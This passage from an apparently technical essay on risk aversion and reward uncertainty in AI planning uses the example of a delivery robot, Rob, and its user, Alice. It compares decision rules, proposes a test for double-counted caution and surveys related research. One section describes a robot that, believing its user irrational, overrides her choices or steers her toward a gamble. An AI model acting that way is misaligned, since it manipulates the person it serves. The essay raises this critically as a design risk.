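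As with worst-case planning, the choice of zero point matters. If the engineer adds 1 to every utility, the logarithm gives route B 2.0797 and route A 2.0794, so Rob crosses the garden after all. The theorem of Klibanoff and colleagues requires φ to shift with the utility, so the engineer should have switched from ln(y) to ln(y − 1). He could also use an exponential φ, −e^(−αy)/α, which gives the same choices wherever the zero is. Rob then takes route A once α is above about 0.14.

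### Once Alice has answered

Now Rob asks Alice about the garden, and she says she doesn't mind. Only one hypothesis is left, so route B scores φ(8) and route A scores φ(7). Route B therefore ranks first for any increasing φ. If she had said she did mind, route B would have scored φ(4), and route A would have ranked first for any increasing φ.

Her risk aversion still matters after she answers, since she values route B at 64 guaranteed parcels rather than its average of 68. Even at 64, route B is better than the 49 from route A.

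A pooled rule instead mixes outcome risk and reward uncertainty into one distribution and applies caution to the mixture. Before Alice answers, route B has a 10% chance of a utility of 2, a 50% chance of 6 and a 40% chance of 10. If Rob averages over the worst half of these cases, he gets 5.2. After she answers, the possible utilities are 6 and 10, and the worst half averages 6. This is still below 7, so he takes route A.

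| How Rob scores route B (route A always scores 7) | Before she answers | After she says she doesn't mind | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over hypotheses | 7.2 | 8 | B |
| Two-layer rule, logarithm (as a sure utility) | 6.96 | 8 | B |
| Two-layer rule, worst half of the hypotheses | 6.4 | 8 | B |
| Two-layer rule, worst hypothesis | 4 | 8 | B |
| Pooled rule, worst half of all cases | 5.2 | 6 | A |

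The third and fifth rows use the same measure, CVaR over the worst half. In the third row, Rob applies it to the hypotheses, so it has no effect once he knows what Alice wants. In the fifth, he also applies it to the coin, so he penalizes a risk that Alice has already penalized with her square root.

### The known-reward test

The example suggests a test for any cautious agent, whose pessimism about the reward should vanish when the reward is known. The engineer gives one hypothesis a probability of 1 and checks whether the agent ranks plans exactly as that hypothesis implies. The smooth model passes because, as Klibanoff and colleagues note, a decision-maker who knew which odds were right would maximise expected utility under them.

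A single correct choice isn't enough to pass. Suppose Rob uses a pooled rule that takes the logarithm of the utility in every case and averages the results. Once Alice has answered, route B scores ½ ln 6 + ½ ln 10 = 2.05, which beats 1.95 for route A, so he chooses correctly. But that score is equivalent to only 60 sure parcels. He would therefore take a third route with a sure 62 if it were offered, although Alice would prefer route B. Comparing certainty equivalents is a better test because it reveals an extra penalty for risk even when the penalty is too small to change the decision.

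The test doesn't require Alice to be an expected utility maximiser. Klibanoff and colleagues say that the inner layer could use rank-dependent utility instead, which works much like Buchak's theory. If Alice doesn't mind the garden and has a linear utility and the risk function p², she values route B at 52 parcels. Rob should then choose it over route A's 49 parcels, and he will if his rule passes the test.

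*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) illustrates the same pattern with marbles. An agent chooses between two transparent boxes of coloured marbles and receives a payoff that depends on the colour it draws. It can see the proportions, so it knows the odds, but in some versions it doesn't know the payoff for blue, which makes it uncertain about the reward. A risk-neutral agent that assumes the worst about blue marbles avoids the box that contains them. As it learns their payoff, the worst-case assumption has less effect, until only the agent's ordinary attitude to risk is left.

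Rob can learn whether Alice minds the garden because he can ask her. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives a new set of axioms for the smooth model and studies the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true odds. When the data can't separate the hypotheses, as with the lava, Rob may never become less pessimistic during use. An engineer can still run the test in simulation by telling Rob the answer.

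Passing the test shows only that the caution is in the right place. A robot that plans with the average reward and one that plans for the worst hypothesis both pass, although they behave very differently before Alice answers. The engineer still has to decide how curved φ should be and whose attitude it should represent.

### Should Alice's attitude govern both layers?

One proposal is to use Alice's own attitude to risk in both places. Dietrich and Jabarian study a general version of this question. Their decision-maker has several candidate valuations, each with a probability of being correct, much as Rob has reward hypotheses. She faces empirical uncertainty about what will happen and normative uncertainty about how good it would be. They call her attitude to either kind of uncertainty neutral if she adds no penalty for it, and impartial if she takes the attitude from the valuations she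 thinks may be correct.

*Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (Jabarian, 2023) illustrates the question with a health authority. Ann has two grams of a medicine, just enough to cure her. Bob and Claire have the same disease but need only one gram each. Curing a person is worth 2. The authority could take Ann's medicine and give it to the other two, which is worth 4 under a utilitarian valuation. A second valuation subtracts 4 from this for taking Ann's property, leaving 0. The authority thinks the two valuations are equally likely to be correct.

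Alternatively, the authority could leave Ann her medicine and give Bob a different one that will cure him but has a 50% chance of a terrible side effect. Under both valuations, the result is worth 4 without the side effect and 0 with it. Both are also risk-averse, so the gamble is worth 1 instead of the average of 2.

Either way, the authority faces an even chance of a result worth 4 or a result worth 0. Dietrich and Jabarian describe four theories that evaluate such options by taking an average, and the theories disagree:

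| Theory | Attitude to empirical uncertainty | Attitude to normative uncertainty | Taking Ann's medicine | Bob's risky medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Impartial | Neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Neutral | Neutral | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse | Neutral | Impartial | 1 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | Impartial | Impartial | 1 | 1 |

The theories differ in what each valuation applies to before averaging. In the standard theory, it applies to the option with its empirical risk. In the ex-post theory, it applies to each final outcome separately, so there is no risk left to penalise. In the reverse theory, it applies separately to the spread of values that each outcome might have. In the ex-ante theory, it applies to the whole spread of possible values, which comes from both empirical risk and uncertainty about values.

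In a 2018 working paper with the same title, Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defended the ex-ante theory, which they called the impartial value theory, because it respects the decision-maker's beliefs about the correct attitude to risk, while the other theories impose their own. Jabarian develops the argument in his thesis, where he says that an authority certain that the correct valuation is risk-averse needs some justification for ignoring risk that comes from doubt about value. He proposes that when every valuation with a positive probability has the same attitude to risk, the overall evaluation should have it too. The ex-ante theory always meets this condition, but the standard theory can violate it.

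The ex-ante theory also applies when the valuations disagree about risk. The penalty for risk is then the average of the penalties under each valuation. If one of the two valuations in the example were risk-neutral, both options would be worth 1.5.

How convincing this is for Rob depends on why Alice dislikes gambles. If she dreads a day with no deliveries, it makes little difference to her whether bad luck or Rob's misunderstanding causes it. If she objects to gambling as such, her attitude to coin tosses may be of little use in deciding how Rob should act when he isn't sure what she wants. Dietrich and Jabarian are more reserved in their 2021 version than in the working paper. They set out the four theories without defending the approach, and leave the defence of impartiality to other work.

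The ex-ante theory is a pooled rule, since it applies each valuation to a single spread that mixes both kinds of uncertainty, but it passes the known-reward test. When only one valuation is left, the theory gives the same rating as that valuation, so it penalizes the coin's risk once, according to Alice's own attitude to risk. A pooled rule fails the test when it adds a risk penalty to numbers that already include one.

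### The expected-value reply

A defender of plain averaging can answer with one of Dietrich and Jabarian's own theorems. All their theories agree about every option if and only if the decision-maker is certain that value is of the von Neumann–Morgenstern type, where the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes. The valuations in the medical example aren't of this type, because they rate an even chance of 4 or 0 at 1 rather than the average, 2.

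The true reward is of this type by definition, since it is a utility that ranks gambles as Alice would. The four theories give the same answer once the hypotheses are written as utilities. In the garden example, suppose Rob instead measures value in sure parcels, so that each hypothesis rates a gamble at its certainty equivalent. Route B is then worth 64 parcels if Alice doesn't mind the garden. If she does mind, its two outcomes are worth 2² = 4 and 6² = 36 parcels, and the gamble is worth 4² = 16.

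| Theory | Route B, measured in sure parcels | Route B, measured in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-post | 58.4 | 7.2 |
| Reverse | 55.8 | 7.2 |
| Standard | 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 16 = 54.4 | 7.2 |
| Ex-ante | 7.2² = 51.8 | 7.2 |

Both hypotheses share Alice's square root, so applying that attitude to the whole mixture is the same as averaging her utilities. The average is 7.2, and its square is the ex-ante figure. If route A delivered 53 parcels, Rob would take it whether he followed the ex-ante theory or averaged utilities. Under the other three theories, measured in parcels, he would take route B. So when the utility already includes Alice's risk aversion, a robot that plans with the average reward does everything the impartial theory requires.

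This also explains a confusing difference in vocabulary. Klibanoff and colleagues call a person neutral if she treats doubt about the odds just as she treats a lottery, as Rob does when he averages utilities. Dietrich and Jabarian would call the same behaviour impartial if he measured value in parcels. They would call him neutral if he averaged 64 and 16 parcels, which corresponds to φ(y) = y² in the smooth model. That curve bends upwards, so Klibanoff and colleagues would then say that Rob likes ambiguity. An engineer who wants a "neutral" robot therefore has to specify whether it should be neutral in utility or in parcels.

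Dietrich and Jabarian reply that hardly anyone is completely certain that value has the von Neumann–Morgenstern form. This is a good point about moral theories, where nobody can define value as they choose. It is weaker for an engineer who builds his hypotheses from Alice's choices between gambles, because he chooses the scale. The point is strong again if he instead asked her how good each outcome would be. His hypotheses then contain none of her pure risk aversion, and he has to decide whether to apply it only to the coin or also to Rob's doubts about her.

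### Setting the second curve separately

The engineer can also choose φ for reasons unrelated to Alice's feelings about gambles, as in the case of the manager who distrusts her own 20%. Rob may know the odds on a road from thousands of trips, while his 20% for the garden comes from an assumed prior and a rough model of how people write rewards. He has reason to be more careful with the garden estimate, even on behalf of someone who loves to gamble.

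Jabarian objects to this kind of rule by comparing two options that are each rated 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. The first option leads to one outcome for sure. The second is a coin toss between outcomes worth 7 and 3 on the first valuation, and 3 and −1 on the second. Both valuations are risk-averse, so the toss is rated 4 and 0, below its averages of 5 and 1. A two-layer rule uses only the two ratings, so it has to treat the options as equally good. But the possible values of the toss are more spread out, with a variance of 8 against 4 for the first option, and Jabarian sees no compelling reason to be indifferent between them.

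This indifference is what the two-layer rule should produce for Rob. The toss has a higher average value, 3 against 2, but it also has more spread, and each valuation already accounts for how much the spread offsets that advantage. Marking the toss down again would count the coin's risk twice. The example can't arise if the hypotheses are utilities, because they would then rate the toss at 5 and 1.

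Whether a curved φ counts caution twice depends on what the numbers already contain and on why the engineer added the curve. In the clearest case, he reads the argument for impartiality, forgets that his hypotheses are already utilities, and takes the square root of every utility in the mixture. Route B then scores the same as a sure utility of 6.92, so Rob takes route A, although applying Alice's attitude correctly gives route B 7.2. In slides for a 2018 talk, Dietrich and Jabarian warn of this "double risk premium". In their impartial theory, they average the ratings without a further discount because each rating is already reduced for both kinds of uncertainty.

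The known-reward test doesn't catch every such mistake. Suppose the engineer applies the square root, φ, only across hypotheses, as a two-layer rule allows. Route B then scores 0.8√8 + 0.2√4, equivalent to a sure utility of 7.09. The rule passes the test because φ has no effect once Alice has answered. If he added φ because Rob's posterior is unreliable, it is a separate precaution. If he added it because Alice is risk-averse, he has counted her risk aversion twice, since averaging her utilities already applies it to Rob's doubts. The robot behaves the same in both cases, so only the engineer's reasons can show whether he has made a mistake.

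He could let Alice choose φ, but there is little point in asking her how cautious Rob should be about the garden, because she knows whether she minds it. He can ask instead about things she has not yet told Rob. Suppose a shortcut would be as good for her as 64 sure parcels if Rob has understood her and as good as 16 if he hasn't, while a longer route would be as good as 49 either way. He could then ask her how likely a misunderstanding would have to be before she wanted Rob to take the longer route.

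An answer of 25% means that she wants Rob to treat his doubts about her like any other gamble, with a straight φ. An answer of 20% corresponds to the exponential curve with α ≈ 0.14, and 10% to α ≈ 0.51. The engineer should state the stakes in sure parcels, as here. If he described the shortcut as a coin toss between 36 and 100 parcels, Alice might hesitate because she dislikes the toss, and he would mistake that for a wish that Rob be more careful about what she wants.

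## Cases in which the designer's risk aversion is ignored

If all of Rob's reward hypotheses are wrong about gambles in the same way, he needs to know how Alice feels about gambles, however careful he is about what she wants.

### A gamble that every hypothesis favours

Suppose Alice's utility is the square root of the number of parcels delivered. Rob can deliver 50 parcels for certain, or take an even chance of delivering 121 or none. The sure delivery has a utility of √50, about 7.07. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 11 = 5.5, the same as delivering 30.25 parcels for certain, so Alice prefers the sure 50.

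But the engineer has given Rob only linear hypotheses. Under each one, every parcel is worth the same amount to Alice, and Rob is unsure only whether that amount is 0.8, 1.2 or something in between.

| | Sure 50 parcels | Even chance of 0 or 121 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each parcel is worth 0.8 | 40 | 48.4 | Toss |
| Each parcel is worth 1 | 50 | 60.5 | Toss |
| Each parcel is worth 1.2 | 60 | 72.6 | Toss |
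| Alice's actual utility | 7.07 | 5.5 | Sure 50 |

Even a worst-case planner chooses the toss, because its lowest score is 48.4, compared with 40 for the sure delivery. Moving the zero point doesn't change this choice, because the toss scores at least 8.4 higher under every hypothesis. Alice gets a gamble that she values at 30.25 parcels when she could have had 50, so by her own valuation she loses 19.75 parcels.

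Pessimism about the reward changes Rob's choice only when his hypotheses disagree about which plan is better, and here they all agree. Rob even passes the known-reward test, because the test compares his choices with what a hypothesis implies rather than with what Alice wants.

A pooled rule that made Rob cautious about the coin as well would give the right answer here, but it would make him too cautious. If he averaged over the worst half of all cases, he would choose even one sure parcel over the toss, although Alice would give up 30 sure parcels for the toss.

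Alice's attitude to risk therefore has to be among the hypotheses. Cheng and colleagues similarly write that a comprehensive model of human values should probably describe risk aversion as well as costs. Adding the right hypothesis is not enough, though, because Rob's choice also depends on how he handles his uncertainty. Suppose he considers a straight line and a square root, scaled so that no parcels scores 0 and 121 parcels scores 121 under both. The toss then scores 60.5 under both, while the sure 50 scores 50 under the straight line and 77.8 under the square root. If Rob averages over the hypotheses, he chooses the sure 50 once the square root has a probability above 38%. If he plans for the worst case, he still takes the toss, because 60.5 is more than 50. He would do better to ask Alice whether she prefers the toss or the sure 50.

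### One life for certain, or a chance of three

Thoma gives two examples in which lives are at stake. In the first, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team would certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody.

A designer who believes all lives are equally valuable will naturally give the centre an objective that is linear in lives saved. Accident 2 then scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and Accident 1 scores 1, so the centre sends the team to Accident 2. It would do the same if the chance of saving three were only 34%, since 0.34 × 3 = 1.02. Uncertainty about how much a life is worth would not change the choice, because doubling the value of a life doubles both scores.

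Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1 given time to deliberate, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. At 34%, she finds it very hard to see what could be wrong with saving one person for certain. These people can value every life equally and still dislike the chance of saving nobody. An objective that measures only value leaves out this pure risk aversion.

Her second example is a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. A person is stumbling at the side of the road ahead, and a car with two passengers is approaching from behind in the right lane. The self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way.

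| Option | Risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance of killing one person | 0.003 |
| Change lanes | 0.1% chance of killing two people | 0.002 |

If the objective is linear in deaths, the car changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and she again thinks this is permissible.

The driving example is less convincing than the rescue. When the chance of saving three people is 34%, someone prefers Accident 1 if she values saving three less than about 2.94 times as much as saving one, so even slight risk aversion is enough. An expected utility maximiser stays in lane only if she regards two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. Buchak's risk function p² also gives different results in the two examples. It favours Accident 1 even at 50%, because 0.25 × 3 is less than 1. But it roughly doubles the weight of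 both small chances of death, so someone who uses it still changes lanes. Changing lanes also has the lower chance of killing anyone, so it isn't obvious which option is more cautious.

Thoma's broader argument doesn't depend on the driving example. She points out that we usually accept a range of attitudes to risk in other people. Defenders of precautionary principles have even argued that caution can be required, as did John Rawls in his account of how people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Thoma concludes that when an artificial agent makes a decision an individual would otherwise have made, designers should align it with that person's attitude to risk as well as their view of which outcomes are good. She reaches a different conclusion for a designer who controls many such agents at once.

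One way to do this is to let users adjust the agent's attitude to risk. Thoma describes a principle, which Buchak has defended, that a designer who doesn't know the user's attitude should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This differs from planning for the worst reward hypothesis. In the parcel example, an agent following the principle would use the square root and take the sure 50, while the worst-case planner took the toss even though the square root was among its hypotheses.

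### When a learner treats caution as a mistake

A learner can also notice Alice's risk aversion and then remove it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how people's biases affect reward inference. They call a person irrational if, for at least one possible reward function, she chooses a policy that doesn't maximize expected return. If the reward is the number of parcels, Alice is irrational by this definition when she turns down the toss.

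One of the biases they simulated resembles her square root. Before planning, a person with this "prospect bias" replaces each positive reward r with log(1 + r), and replaces losses with their logarithms, scaled by how much she dislikes losing. For such a person, the sure 50 parcels score log 51, about 3.93, and the toss scores ½ log 122, about 2.40. A robot with this model would correctly predict that she chooses the sure 50. But if it then planned for the reward without the bias, it would take the toss on her behalf.

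Chan and colleagues studied how much a robot can learn from biased people, and they don't argue that it should gamble on their behalf. They say they used simulated people because checking the method on real people would require inferring their rewards first, and wrong assumptions about their biases would make those inferences wrong.

More observation can't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Alice's choices between parcel gambles fit all of these descriptions:

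| Reward for x parcels | How Alice chooses | What a robot that maximises this reward would pick |
|---|---|---|
| √x | She maximises the average reward | Sure 50 |
| x | She takes the square root of each reward, then maximises the average | Toss |
| −√x | She minimises the average reward | Toss |

The three rows predict the same choices in every situation. If the robot already assumes that Alice maximises her average utility, watching her in several environments can narrow down what her utility is, but it can't test that assumption.

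Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner, as in the third row, barely lengthens the description. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable way to choose. An engineer makes such an assumption by labeling risk aversion either a bias or a preference.

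### Mistakes that a robot should correct

There is a good case for correcting some biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that if a systematic bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing an option, a learner that treats her errors as random may conclude that she doesn't want it. Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and had a robot assume that they were rational apart from random errors. The robot's conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It often did much better if it knew the type of bias, even without knowing the exact strength.

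The clearest mistakes are about probabilities. Suppose Rob offers Alice 50 sure parcels or an even chance of 400 or none, but she wrongly believes that the chance of 400 is only 20%. She calculates the gamble's expected utility as 0.2 × 20 = 4, so she takes the sure 50. At the true odds its expected utility is 10, equivalent to 100 sure parcels. If Rob corrects her belief and takes the gamble, he gives her what she wants by her own standards. He should still turn down the even chance of 121 or none, because correcting her belief doesn't change her square-root utility function.

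A misjudged probability can look like an attitude to risk. Someone who applies the risk function p² to a 50% chance makes the same choice as a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance is 25%. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that researchers have difficulty separating the two. But if Alice accepts the stated odds and still refuses the gamble, a false belief about the odds doesn't explain her choice.

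Choices that depend on wording are also suspect. The best-known example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, which *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reproduces. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. In the original study, 72% of participants chose the first programme. When the question described the same programmes by how many people would die, 78% chose the gamble.

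The framing effect is robust but doesn't apply to everyone. *Online panels in social science research* reports a replication in which 73.7% of Mechanical Turk workers chose the sure option when the question was about lives saved, and 41.0% when it was about deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least about a third of the workers would have switched with the wording. Some of the others may have preferred the sure option either way.

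A robot has good reason not to base a reward on the answer to only one version of such a question. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent between them under either wording, and the reversal therefore doesn't show that people are risk-neutral. The engineer has learned that the wording influenced the answer, but he still has to find out what Alice thinks when she sees both versions side by side.

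### Caution that survives reflection

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, presenting some of them in more than one way. They then showed students pairs of their own answers that conflicted under expected utility theory and asked whether it made sense for the two to differ. Students could change either answer, both or neither.

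Among the 237 students who took part again two to four weeks later, the rate of inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Given the chance to revise their original answers, they did so 46.0% of the time when the answers conflicted but only 1.9% of the time when the answers already agreed, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked.

The strongest argument for correcting choices is that the students themselves rejected many of their first answers. But Benjamin and colleagues found no evidence that reflection systematically changed how risk-averse the students were, although the variance of the random error in their choices fell by an estimated 70%. The estimates of risk aversion are noisy, and the stakes were hypothetical. Still, a learner that replaced these students' choices with risk-neutral ones would have removed risk aversion that the students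 seem to have kept after reflection.

Alice's square-root utility function satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory, so even an engineer who regards every violation of the axioms as a mistake has no reason to change her choice of a guaranteed 50 parcels. Preferences like those in Allais's lotteries are harder cases because they do violate the axioms.

Researchers disagree about whether people regard those violations as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found that many people wanted their choices to follow the standard axioms and revised choices that didn't. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence that people saw violations of transitivity (which rules out cyclic preferences) and of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as mistakes, but no such evidence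 for the independence axiom, which Allais's lotteries challenge. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms, so a refusal to revise isn't always a considered rejection of the axiom.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, modified the experiment to give people a fairer chance to reject an axiom. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept the choice and also declined to endorse the axiom. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. They could classify roughly half the people in the sample, and 52% of those deliberately broke at least one axiom. Both figures may have been raised by the choice of lotteries, which were picked because the fear of regret gives people a reason to break the axioms. An engineer who automatically corrects Allais-type choices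 would probably override some people's considered preferences, but leaving all such choices uncorrected would preserve some errors.

Reflection isn't fully reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So Alice's considered view may depend on who talks to her and what they say. This is a reason to present both sides when asking her to reconsider, and to record her answer as uncertain if it keeps changing.

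The error matters more when the robot can also influence Alice's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot that believes a person is irrational can expect to gain by overriding her decisions. If Rob believes that Alice values every parcel equally, he calculates that she loses 10.5 parcels on average each time she picks the sure 50 over the toss. He then has a reason to make the decision for her or steer her towards the toss. Her refusals will not change his mind, because his model of her bias predicts them.

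Rob can avoid this by keeping both explanations among his hypotheses and testing them with Alice. He can tell her that the toss delivers 60.5 parcels on average, state the odds, and describe the result both as parcels delivered and as parcels lost. If she then takes the toss, her earlier refusal was probably a mistake. If she still wants the sure 50, he should deliver the 50.

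## Cases in which caution is counted twice

A robot that respects Alice's wish for a guaranteed 50 parcels can still be more cautious than she is. Different people often build different parts of a system, so someone may add her caution to one part without knowing that another part already includes it.

### A second square root

Suppose Alice's utility is again the square root of the number of parcels, and one route delivers either 9 or 64 parcels with equal probability. Its expected utility is ½ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5.5, so she values the route as much as 5.5² = 30.25 parcels delivered for certain. An engineer has fitted this utility function to her choices between gambles and stored it as the reward.

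A colleague who has heard that Alice is risk-averse then builds the planner to take the square root of each return before averaging. The route now scores ½√3 + ½√8 = 2.28, the same as a sure 27.0 parcels. If another route delivers a sure 28, Rob takes it. Alice would have chosen the gamble, and by her own valuation she loses 2.25 parcels.

The loss is small here because even the worse outcome delivers something, unlike the coin toss on the ridge road.

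The engineers can fix this by removing one of the two roots. They can keep the curved reward and have the planner average it, or store the reward in parcels and have the planner apply the root once. They would have found the problem with the known-reward test, because the planner assigns the route a value of 27.0 parcels, while the reward implies 30.25.

But applying two curves in a row is sometimes correct. Suppose the engineer learned the square root by asking Alice how many hours of free time she would trade for a sure delivery. She would trade 3 hours for 9 parcels and 8 hours for 64. These answers don't include her attitude to pure risk. If that attitude follows the exponential curve of Alaoui and Penta with α = 0.1, the route is worth 5.19 hours to her, or 26.9 parcels. She would therefore prefer the sure 28, so the planner needs the second curve.

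The two situations produce almost the same numbers, so the engineers can tell them apart only if they know which questions produced the first curve. Friedman, in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, defends the older view that risk aversion is simply the declining marginal utility of income. If he is right, there is no separate attitude for a second curve to represent. He also points out that we can't infer how a person values extra amounts of other goods from her risk aversion about income, which matters if the colleague's evidence about Alice comes from how she invests her savings.

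### A collision that costs too much

A learner can also build Alice's caution into the reward without anyone noticing. Suppose she will accept a delay of up to 10 minutes to avoid a 1% risk of a minor collision, and she minds every minute equally. Like the more cautious simulated users of Tung and colleagues, she weights a probability p by the economist Drazen Prelec's formula, exp(−(−ln p)^0.5), so she treats a 1% chance as if it were 11.7%. A collision is therefore as bad to her as a delay of 10 ÷ 0.117 = 85.5 minutes.

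A risk-neutral learner does not adjust the 1% for Alice's risk aversion. It divides 10 minutes by 0.01 and infers that she considers a collision as bad as a 1,000-minute delay. The table shows the longest delay that Alice would accept at three levels of risk, and the longest that Rob would accept with the learned penalty.

| Chance of a collision | Alice | Rob, planning neutrally | Rob, weighting the chance again |
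|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.2 minutes | 1 minute | 72 minutes |
| 1% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 117 minutes |
| 10% | 18.7 minutes | 100 minutes | 219 minutes |

If Rob plans risk-neutrally with the learned cost, he acts correctly when the risk of a collision is 1%, because that is the risk he learned from. He is too cautious at 10% and too bold at 0.1%. Rob has counted Alice's caution only once, so this isn't double counting, but he has treated it as part of the cost of a collision instead of as part of how she weighs probabilities.

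Caution is counted twice once an engineer gives Rob a planner that weights probabilities as Alice does. Rob then accepts a delay of almost two hours to avoid a 1% risk. The delays he accepts are 11.7 times too long at every level of risk, because the penalty he learned is 11.7 times too high.

Planners based on CVaR, which are more common, cause a similar problem. Tung and colleagues note that these methods make the robot's planner sensitive to risk but do not model the person's sensitivity to risk when she states her preferences. If Rob averages over the worst 10% of runs, a 1% chance of a collision becomes a 10% chance within that group. With the learned penalty of 1,000 minutes, he accepts a delay of up to 100 minutes to avoid the collision.

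To fix this, the engineer can ask Alice about more than one level of risk. At a 10% risk, a risk-neutral person with a collision cost of 1,000 would accept a delay of up to 100 minutes, but Alice accepts at most 18.7. He can also ask how long a delay she would accept to avoid a certain collision, and she will answer 85.5 minutes. Rob can then plan with a collision cost of 85.5 and apply her weighting once.

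If Alice decides on reflection that she has been exaggerating small chances by mistake, Rob should instead keep the cost of 85.5 minutes and drop the weighting. He would then accept a delay of only about 51 seconds to avoid a 1% risk. The learned cost of 1,000 is wrong whether or not Alice considers her weighting a mistake.

### A coin toss mistaken for a doubt

Suppose Rob can take a ferry across a river. Crossing delivers 25 or 144 parcels with equal probability, depending on the current, while staying on the near bank delivers 64. Under Alice's square-root utility, crossing has an expected utility of ½ × 5 + ½ × 12 = 8.5 and staying has a utility of 8, so she would want Rob to cross.

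Rob learns from a log that lists each action and the score Alice gave the result, but not the current. Some crossings scored 5 and others 12. Rob's learner assumes that the same action always has the same result, so it can explain the scores only with two reward hypotheses, one under which crossing is worth 5 and one under which it is worth 12. If Rob plans for the worst hypothesis, he compares 5 with 8 and never crosses.

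Milder pessimism also keeps him on the near bank. If the second curve φ is the logarithm, the crossing scores the same as a sure 60 parcels. Alice's square root has already reduced the crossing's value from an average of 84.5 parcels to 72.25, and the logarithm subtracts another 12.25 for the same coin toss.

The mistake would do no harm if Rob averaged over his hypotheses, because he would still get 8.5. A team could therefore make this mistake for years and notice it only when someone adds pessimism to the planner.

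One sign of the mistake is that Alice can't resolve the doubt. If Rob asks her whether a crossing is worth 5 or 12, she will say it depends on how many parcels arrive. Both scores keep appearing however often he crosses, so neither hypothesis is eliminated and his pessimism never fades. The engineer should record the number of parcels delivered and treat the current as a chance event within each hypothesis. A two-layer rule then gives the crossing an expected utility of 8.5 before it applies any pessimism, and Rob crosses.

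### When Rob doesn't know how cautious Alice is

Rob can be uncertain about Alice's attitude to risk. Suppose he has two hypotheses about her utility for x parcels, x/100 and √x/10. Both give 0 for no parcels and 1 for 100. He has to choose between 36 parcels for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100.

If the straight line is right, Alice wants the gamble, which is worth 50 sure parcels to her. If the square root is right, she wants the sure 36, because the gamble is worth only 25. Rob's choice depends on how he puts the two hypotheses on a common scale:

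| Scale | Sure 36 (line, root) | Gamble (line, root) | Worst-case choice | If he averages, he takes the sure 36 when the root's probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, with 100 parcels worth 1 | 0.36, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | Gamble | 58% |
| Utility, with 36 parcels worth 36 | 36, 36 | 50, 30 | Sure 36 | 70% |
| Certainty equivalent | 36, 36 | 50, 25 | Sure 36 | 56% |

The first two rows differ only in scale, so they describe the same two attitudes to risk, yet the worst-case planner chooses differently in each. Averaging is less sensitive to scale, but scale still affects how much evidence of caution Rob needs before he plays safe.

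Certainty equivalents have the advantage that a sure 36 parcels counts as 36 under every hypothesis. But if one hypothesis is more risk-averse than the rest about every gamble, a planner that scores each option by its lowest certainty equivalent will always follow that hypothesis. This resembles Buchak's principle of adopting the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, except that a carelessly chosen list of hypotheses may include unreasonable attitudes, which the principle excludes.

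Suppose the engineer adds the fourth root of x for completeness and gives it a probability of 1%. The gamble is worth only 6.25 sure parcels under that hypothesis, so Rob would now take a sure 7. If Alice's utility is really the square root, she would rather have the gamble, which is worth 25 sure parcels to her. Rob has counted her risk aversion once as a preference and then added more caution because he was unsure how strong it was.

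The best remedy is to ask Alice whether she would take the gamble or the sure 36, because her answer would distinguish between the original two hypotheses. Until she answers, the engineer should list only attitudes he has some reason to attribute to her and choose the scale deliberately.

### Extra caution on purpose

An engineer may still have good reasons to make Rob more cautious than Alice, most obviously that some harm can't be undone. Suppose Rob can take a shortcut over a patch of bare soil. There is an 80% chance that nothing is growing there and Alice gains 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance that Rob destroys her seedlings and she loses 3. The average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so a planner that includes only these two outcomes takes the shortcut.

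Now suppose Rob can ask Alice first, which reduces the reward by 0.1. He takes the shortcut only if she says that the soil is empty, so asking is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Plain averaging is enough to make him wait, provided his planner includes asking as an option. If the planner can't represent that option, a penalty for uncertain and irreversible actions is a reasonable substitute. But if someone later adds the option and forgets to remove the penalty, Rob will count the benefit of waiting twice.

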